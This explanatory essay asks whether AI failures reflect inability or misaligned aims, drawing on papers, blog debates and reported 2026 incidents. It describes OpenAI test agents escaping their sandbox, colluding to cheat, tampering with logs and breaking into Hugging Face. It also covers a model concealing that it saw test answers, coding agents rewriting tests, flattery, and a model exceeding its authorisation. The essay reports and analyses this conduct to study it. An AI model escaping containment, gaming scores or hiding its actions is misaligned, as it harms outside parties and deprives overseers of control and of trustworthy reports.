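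Accidents caused by incompetence could help in the same way, since a frightened public may not care whether a drone killed civilians through stupidity or disobedience. But people also have to choose the right remedy. In Bostrom's story, after a truck crash and a mistaken drone strike, some people call for regulation and others for smarter machines, and the second group gets its way.

### When safety measures postpone the failure

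Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that preventing early failures could even be harmful. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling eventually, so anyone who gives it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death. The three philosophers apply the same reasoning to AI:

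1. AI will fail at some point, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

The conclusion is that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. They think the argument withstands the obvious replies.

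Whether premise 2 is true depends on what happens after the first failure. In an invented example, a failure kills 10,000 people if it happens in the first year, 20,000 in the second and so on, up to 100,000 in the tenth. The chance of a failure each year is 50% without safety measures and 10% with them.

| Expected deaths over ten years | Without safety measures | With safety measures |
|---|---|---|
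| The first failure ends AI development | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Development continues after every failure | 275,000 | 55,000 |

If the first failure ends AI development, the philosophers are right and the safety measures lead to 10,000 more deaths. If development continues, the measures save 220,000 lives because they also prevent most later failures. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if their reasoning is right about one climb, it is right about every climb. But a climber who falls has to start again from the ground, whereas AI companies would still have their models and chips after an accident.

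A small failure may also be less likely than a large one to end development. If so, the relevant figures are 275,000 deaths without safety measures and 30,000 with them, which is the best case for safety. Cappelen and colleagues call the hope that a larger failure would end development for good "somewhat naive", but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

Premise 1 is also uncertain. If the yearly chance of failure started at 10% and halved every year, the chance of ever having a failure would be only about 19%. The philosophers doubt that safety can keep improving like this, because it always depends on fallible people and equipment. They also think preventing harm takes much more precision than causing it. These are good reasons to expect progress to slow, but they don't show that a disaster is certain.

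Premise 3 fits some safety measures much better than others. Training a chatbot to stop giving embarrassing answers is like giving a climber chalk if it makes the product look safe and encourages the company to give it more power. Narrow permissions are more like handles fixed to the rock, which Cappelen and colleagues accept could be a great idea. They make a failure less likely and can also limit the damage if one happens. A pause in training more powerful systems limits the possible damage too, like keeping the climber closer to the ground.

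The argument sets its threshold for failure at 10,000 deaths, so a deleted database or a failed break-in doesn't count. Developers can study these smaller incidents and improve their systems before one kills that many people, without leaving a dangerous system unprotected to find out what is wrong with it.

### A superintelligence could make mistakes too

A system could be better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks and still make mistakes. Alfred Russel Wallace discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, but he also believed that mediums could contact the dead. A superintelligence might have equally surprising blind spots, especially when it tried something that nobody had done before.

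If a capable system had hostile aims, its mistakes could save people by revealing its plans. If it had to hide those plans for five years and had a 0.1% chance each day of giving itself away, it would have about a 16% chance of never slipping. Its overseers would still have to notice a slip and understand it, which might be difficult if the system was much cleverer than they were.

Even if a capable system had the right aims, its mistakes would still make it dangerous. People might let it run power grids, hospitals and farms, where it would make so many decisions that even a tiny error rate could mean serious errors every day. People could catch some of these errors by watching the results, but they might not understand the decisions well enough to stop an error before it did harm.

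## Whether a failure shows inability or a wrong aim

A system that fails at its task can do the same damage as one that succeeds at the wrong task. Someone who sees only the damage may call either system stupid, but the word fits only the first, since the second is already good at what it does.

### The drone and the hat

In *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, the blogger Ozy Brennan explains the difference between inability and a wrong goal using the example of a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim its weapon or interpret what its camera shows, or it may have learned the wrong lesson. If every soldier in its training data wore a hat and no civilian did, it could have learned to shoot people in hats, including a child wearing one. Brennan calls the drone incapable in the first case and misaligned in the second, meaning that it pursues something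 its makers didn't intend.

In an invented example, ten soldiers and five civilians are wearing hats, and many other civilians are not. One drone fires once at each soldier, and another fires once at everyone in a hat. Each missed shot has a 10% chance of killing a civilian. If better engineering made both drones miss less often, the first would kill fewer civilians and the second would kill more.

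| Civilians killed on average | 60% of shots hit | 95% of shots hit |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that fires at soldiers | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Drone that fires at hats | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Better aim nearly eliminates civilian deaths from the drone that can't aim but increases deaths from the one that shoots at hats. Brennan concludes that the drone that can't aim is much safer. Inability isn't always safer, since a drone that mistook every moving shape for a soldier could kill more people than either. But the practical advice holds, because engineers who mistake the hat drone for a poor shot will improve its aim and make it deadlier.

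They can't tell from one child's death which drone they have. They would have to show it simulated children with and without hats and see whether the hats make a difference. Researchers used the same method on the game-playing agent that seemed to be collecting coins. They moved the coin and found that the agent wasn't aiming for it.

The hat drone has no concept of a soldier, but that is no reason to expect it to miss what it aims at. A critic could still call it stupid, and would be right if "stupid" means lacking understanding. Many wrong aims probably begin with a system that never learned the distinction its makers cared about.

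Brennan thinks many of the failures people laugh at show a wrong aim rather than inability. Chatbots can easily write a sentence that disagrees with a user, but they flatter users because the people who rated their answers during training preferred agreement. Coding agents sometimes rewrite the tests a program has to pass instead of fixing the program, because training rewarded passing the tests. Brennan accepts that current models mostly behave as people want and that their failures aren't disastrous.

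### A model that learned the opposite

OpenAI accidentally produced an unusually clear example. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI later used on ChatGPT. A second model learned to predict people's ratings, and training pushed the language model towards text with high predicted ratings, while a penalty kept it from drifting too far from natural language. Training maximised *r* − β*D*, where *r* is the predicted rating, *D* is the drift and β is the weight of the penalty.

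While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the rating, *r*. Reversing the whole formula would usually produce gibberish, because −*r* + β*D* rewards drift. But this bug also changed the sign of the drift term, β*D*, so training maximised −*r* − β*D*, which still penalised drift. The model therefore learned to write fluent text that people would rate badly. Raters had been told to give very low marks to anything sexually explicit, and the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to halt training, like the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to stop the production line.

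The model that responded to a polite sentence with pornography had learned very well from its training, though a user would think it was broken. A more capable model would probably have learned the same behavior faster.

The same researchers also trained a model to summarise news articles, and it ended up copying whole sentences from the article 98% of the time. They had told raters to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but not copying. A version that had learned from human-written summaries copied far less, so inability alone does not explain the copying. But when the researchers checked 30 summaries from each version, 29 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with only 19 of the other's. Inability and aim were connected here, because the underlying model paraphrased badly and copying was therefore the surest way to earn a good rating.

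### Why chatbots guess

Hallucination also combines inability with a wrong aim. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong. It evidently didn't know the date, but it could have followed the instruction by writing "I don't know".

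The researchers, most of whom work at OpenAI, explain the two parts of this failure separately. The false belief, so to speak, comes from the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They prove that a model trained on error-free text will still make errors. A model that wrote only true statements could also be used to judge whether a statement is true, by checking whether the model gives it a high enough probability, so writing true statements is at least as hard as judging them. If a model used this way misclassifies 10% of a collection of statements, half of them true and half false, then at least about 20% of what it writes will be false. This holds when there are many more false answers than true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

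When facts follow no pattern, a model can't use some of them to judge claims about others. It can learn the rules of spelling, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule comes from Alan Turing's estimate that when many things in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

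A model can still decline to answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger result, a proof by other researchers that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a hallucination-free system is easy to build. It could use a list of questions and answers plus a calculator, and respond "I don't know" to everything else.

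They think models keep guessing because of how developers grade them afterwards. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first admits ignorance on the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets 6 of them right, and scores 76. A company choosing by score would pick the second model, even though it made 24 false statements.

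Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. For a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. Even a 1-point penalty would lower the bluffer's score in the example to 52.

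Some evidence suggests that models can detect their own likely errors better than their answers indicate. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites work in which larger models could estimate fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice questions were right. OpenAI's chart for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, shows that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy after the first stage of training, but less closely after the later stage that used rewards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, so the rewards can train models to answer confidently even when they are likely to be wrong.

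Brennan therefore has good reason to call this kind of hallucination misalignment, but not every false answer is misalignment. DeepSeek-V3 also failed to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in ten tries, while a related model that spelled the word out letter by letter counted correctly. The first model simply wasn't good at counting letters. And although Kalai and colleagues prove that right-or-wrong grading favours guessing, they don't measure how much less models would guess if the grading changed. Their emphasis on public tests also understates the companies' responsibility, because a company can penalise bluffing in its own training even if leaderboards reward it.

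### Is every bug a wrong aim?

One of Brennan's readers objected that this definition would make any software that doesn't do what people want misaligned, including "old school buggy code". The reader wrote that researchers began to study alignment because it seemed to involve a new kind of failure, in which the machine becomes actively hostile. Flattery and invented birthdays don't seem to be failures of that kind.

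The objection is right that a definition covering every bug would be useless, but the word "pursues" can exclude most bugs. A system pursues an outcome if it gets there from different starting points and finds another way when blocked. The faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, created false shortfalls, but the program did nothing to keep a shortfall in place if a clerk corrected the figures. An agent that can't edit the tests, and instead writes a program that recognises them and prints the expected answers, is pursuing a passing result. A second sign of a wrong aim rather than inability is that the system can do what people wanted when the rewards or instructions change. A third, shown in the drone table, is that more skill brings more of the unwanted result.

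By these signs, the hat drone and the model with the reversed reward both have wrong aims, even though the model's came from an ordinary bug in the training code. The PocketOS agent that deleted a live database probably didn't have a wrong aim, since it was trying to fix a login problem and misunderstood what its command would delete. Flattery is a borderline case because it may be only a habit that different instructions would remove.

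The reader's point about hostility still counts against some of Brennan's conclusions. A chatbot that bluffs to get a better score resembles a system that plots against its makers only in that both were rewarded for the wrong thing. Brennan needs further evidence about planning and resistance to correction before inferring much about the frightening failures from the everyday ones.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

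If AI systems often pursue wrong aims, their mistakes should have a pattern. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), working in a research programme run by Anthropic, looked for such a pattern. They asked whether very capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing goals that nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" that pursues nothing in particular.

The researchers used a standard formula from statistics, in which average squared error equals bias squared plus variance. Bias is how far a system's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. For example, if a kitchen scale always reads 110 for a 100-gram weight, its average squared error is 100, all from bias. If it reads 90 half the time and 110 the other half, the error is still 100, but all from variance. If it alternates between 100 and 120, the error is 200, half from each.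 The researchers call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the three cases score 0, 1 and 0.5.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions meant to reveal unsafe attitudes. Each model usually answered each question at least 30 times. The researchers adapted the formula to each type of task. For software repairs, for example, they compared which automatic tests each attempt passed. They also trained small models to imitate a simple program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

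In every setting, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this. To test this, the researchers split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

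Size had a less consistent effect. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or more incoherent, though the researchers call this trend noisy. In the experiment with the small models, greater size reduced bias much faster than variance, as if the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

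Averaging several answers helped in the way theory predicts. Averaging four readings from the scale that alternates at random between 100 and 120 grams cuts the variance from 100 to 25 but leaves the bias, so the result is still about 10 grams off. The method is also little use to an agent that acts in the world, because it can't average actions such as deleting a database.

Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If they are right, the critics who fear AI's mistakes are worried about the more likely danger, and making models larger won't by itself eliminate those mistakes.

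### Objections to the study

The forum user RobertM replied in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the measure doesn't support this inference. Error-incoherence is variance's share of the total error, and doesn't measure how large that total is. Suppose a model's squared bias falls from 10 to 1 and its variance from 10 to 4. Its errors are now smaller and its answers steadier, but its error-incoherence has risen from 50% to 80%. A system could overpower humanity while making very few mistakes and still get a high score if those mistakes were random. RobertM also thought the results on model size were mixed at best, arguing that in most of the experiments the larger models were at least as coherent as the smaller ones.

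His other objection is that the study separates errors that repeat (bias) from errors that vary (variance), which is not the same as separating inability from wrong aims. Bias can come from either. A small model that always stops short of the lowest point may just be bad at mathematics, so its consistency doesn't show that it has a goal. Conversely, an agent that seeks a high score by whatever route is open may do something different each time, and a researcher who recorded only its actions would see variance.

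One of the researchers conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured. Another apologised for the blog post that accompanied the study and revised it, but still defended the main finding about length as extremely robust. He also argued that a secretly scheming system would appear in their data as bias because it would keep bringing about the same unwanted outcome, though this is true only if the researchers measure that outcome.

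*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* offers an innocent explanation for the finding about length. A short argument can make only one or two answers to a question look right, while a long one can make nearly any answer look right. The scatter would then come from the questions, regardless of who answered them. This explanation fits multiple-choice questions well, but it fits software repairs less well because the researchers scored each attempted repair by running the program.

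A third reply, *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, suggests sorting the errors by cause. An agent may lose track of an earlier instruction, fail to look for information it needed, or understand the situation and do the harmful thing anyway. To find out which, researchers could repeat the instruction just before the critical step. If the agent then behaves, it had lost track. If not, they could offer it an easy way to ask for more information. Only failures that persist after both changes would suggest a wrong aim. The email agent that lost Summer Yue's instruction would probably have behaved after the first change, and the PocketOS agent might have behaved after the second. The author predicts that few failures would persist, but did not run the tests.

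Hägele and colleagues believe that none of their tasks rewarded the wrong thing to any meaningful extent. They acknowledge this as a limitation, and it matters more than most of these objections. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models become more capable. The summer after they published, some of OpenAI's agents were working for a score they could raise by cheating.

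### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. During the test, agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. Newton, in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, called it the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack by themselves. Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI apparently discovered only several days later that its agents were responsible.

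METR and Redwood Research then investigated the agents' behaviour, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents took part between 7 and 13 July, each in its own supposedly separate environment. Within four hours they developed a way of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it, and tried to tamper with the logs. According to first reports, they had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers, but METR later judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

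METR counted about 700 agents that joined the attack, but *Brief independent investigation* quotes one that refused because it considered another agent's actions malicious. If a researcher scored joining as 1 and staying out as 0, with 0 as the right answer, squared bias would account for about 58% of the error and variance for 42%. That calculation treats the agents as independent, but they were reading each other's messages.

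A failure to recognise the rule doesn't seem to explain the attack. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible, and added "peers doing it. We should continue." What a model writes doesn't reliably show why it acts, as the confessions from Replit's and PocketOS's agents illustrated. But this text is better evidence than a confession, because the agent wrote it while deciding what to do rather than in reply to an angry customer.

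The aim was also foolish by ordinary standards. The agents used great skill to improve their results on a test that OpenAI would presumably throw out as soon as it learned how they had done it. A human hacker with the same skills would probably have seen that the better results would be worthless.

### Five readings of one attack

In *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander sees the incident as a textbook case of misalignment. In defence of OpenAI and its model, he notes that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, that OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and that its test environment may have been badly built. But he rejects the defence that the system was only doing what it was told, because he says that is how misalignment "was always going to work". He compares it to the old thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the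 whole world into paperclips. He argues that early chatbots imitated text and had no such drive, but companies have since trained models on long tasks and rewarded them for succeeding, and the models have learned to succeed by means nobody wanted.

The computer scientist Cal Newport blames the experimenters. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he writes that millions of programmers use agents with few problems, but that OpenAI removed restrictions from a large group of agents and released them into a poorly contained environment. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic can build a superintelligence, and he expects their behaviour to lead to "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

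In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Eryk Salvaggio objects to the idea that the machine had a mind of its own. OpenAI switched off the safeguards, set tasks that nobody had ever solved, gave the models no way to give up and didn't watch what they did. Nearly all of the 1,200 agents were copies of one model rather than separate minds, and running a model 1,000 times can mean "a chance to make one mistake 1,000 times". He worries that people are withdrawing their own judgement and then blaming the system.

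According to his figures on the impossible tasks, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. This supports Salvaggio, because a test without those tasks might have passed without incident. It supports Alexander equally, because a system that pursues success would look for another way to succeed when it couldn't do so honestly.

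In Brangham and Norris's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, Marcus told PBS that AI systems are clearly getting more powerful, partly because developers make them repeat a task until they get it right. But he said they are still "fundamentally not actually that smart", since nobody can tell them not to steal credentials and expect them to understand. He criticised OpenAI mainly for weak containment and monitoring. One agent had written that its attack was "arguably unauthorized", which a basic monitoring system should have caught. He said security companies were calling it amateur hour. He wants industry standards that develop over time, and criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm.

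Newton was more concerned with people who dismissed the story. After he posted about the agents' notes to each other, Bluesky users told him that the story was a marketing stunt, that a program without intentions is nothing to worry about, or that the models were only copying hacker stories from their training data. He called the first claim ridiculous because OpenAI had lost control of its models and the police were involved. He added that a company whose data is being stolen won't much care whether the thief is sentient or where it got the idea. He thought all three arguments encouraged people to stop thinking about AI. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

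The charge of denial fits the Bluesky users better than it fits Newport, Salvaggio or Marcus, who all think the attack was serious and want companies to behave differently. Newton says that the companies are responsible for their models and that the models are not fully under their control. The other readings are consistent with both claims. Better monitoring would probably have stopped the attack, and so would a model that gave up when its task was impossible.

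The readings lead to different expectations. If the set-up was the main cause, the same models should behave well in a properly run test and in ordinary use. If training has given them a wrong aim, similar behaviour should appear in many settings, including some with good safeguards. Newport's comparison with everyday agents doesn't settle this, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on a model that had not been released to customers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic's agents have also escaped to cheat on tasks. This supports Alexander's view, but if most of those incidents also happened in loosely supervised tests, it supports Newport and Marcus too.

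Alexander adds a case from Anthropic that poor supervision can't explain. The model Claude Mythos came across the answers to a test it was taking. Researchers used a tool to translate its internal activity into words and found that it was working out how to hide that it had seen them. If the translation was accurate, a model can recognize that it is breaking a rule and carry on. Nobody knows how often that happens. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the worst incidents and trace the "motives" back to the training that produced them. One commenter complained that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms for the investigators' access in the Hugging Face case.

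### Skilled but undependable

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over a similar weakness. In internal tests, the model sometimes did things it had not been authorised to do.

This failure could show inability or a wrong aim. A model may overstep because it forgets the limits during a long task, in which case a better memory or a timely reminder would help. Or it may overstep because doing so helps it finish, in which case greater skill would give it more ways to overstep. The reports include neither the cause nor a rate. OpenAI found this problem before customers had the model, but it learned about the attack on Hugging Face only after the damage was done.

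"Stupid" is a poor description of such systems if it refers to their results, because they succeeded in breaking in. Under the earlier classification, the break-in was a harm from success. The word may still describe their understanding, as Marcus says. But his 2023 argument about mediocre AI doesn't cover this case. He argued that a weak system is dangerous because people give it access, but OpenAI had not given its agents access to Hugging Face, and they needed skill to get it.

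The part of the critics' claim that holds up is that nobody can depend on these systems to follow their instructions. A mediocre system with real powers does harm by making mistakes, while a skilled one does harm because it sometimes sets out to do something forbidden and does it well.

The second kind of harm grows as models become more skilled, unless they also become more dependable. Suppose a company runs an agent 10,000 times and it oversteps in one run out of 1,000. Suppose also that every overstep is an attempt to break into another company, and that 1% of these attempts succeed. The company can then expect 0.1 break-ins. A later model that oversteps equally rarely but succeeds half the time would be expected to cause five. To bring the figure back to 0.1, developers would have to reduce overstepping to one run in 50,000. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take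 about 150,000 realistic runs without a single violation.
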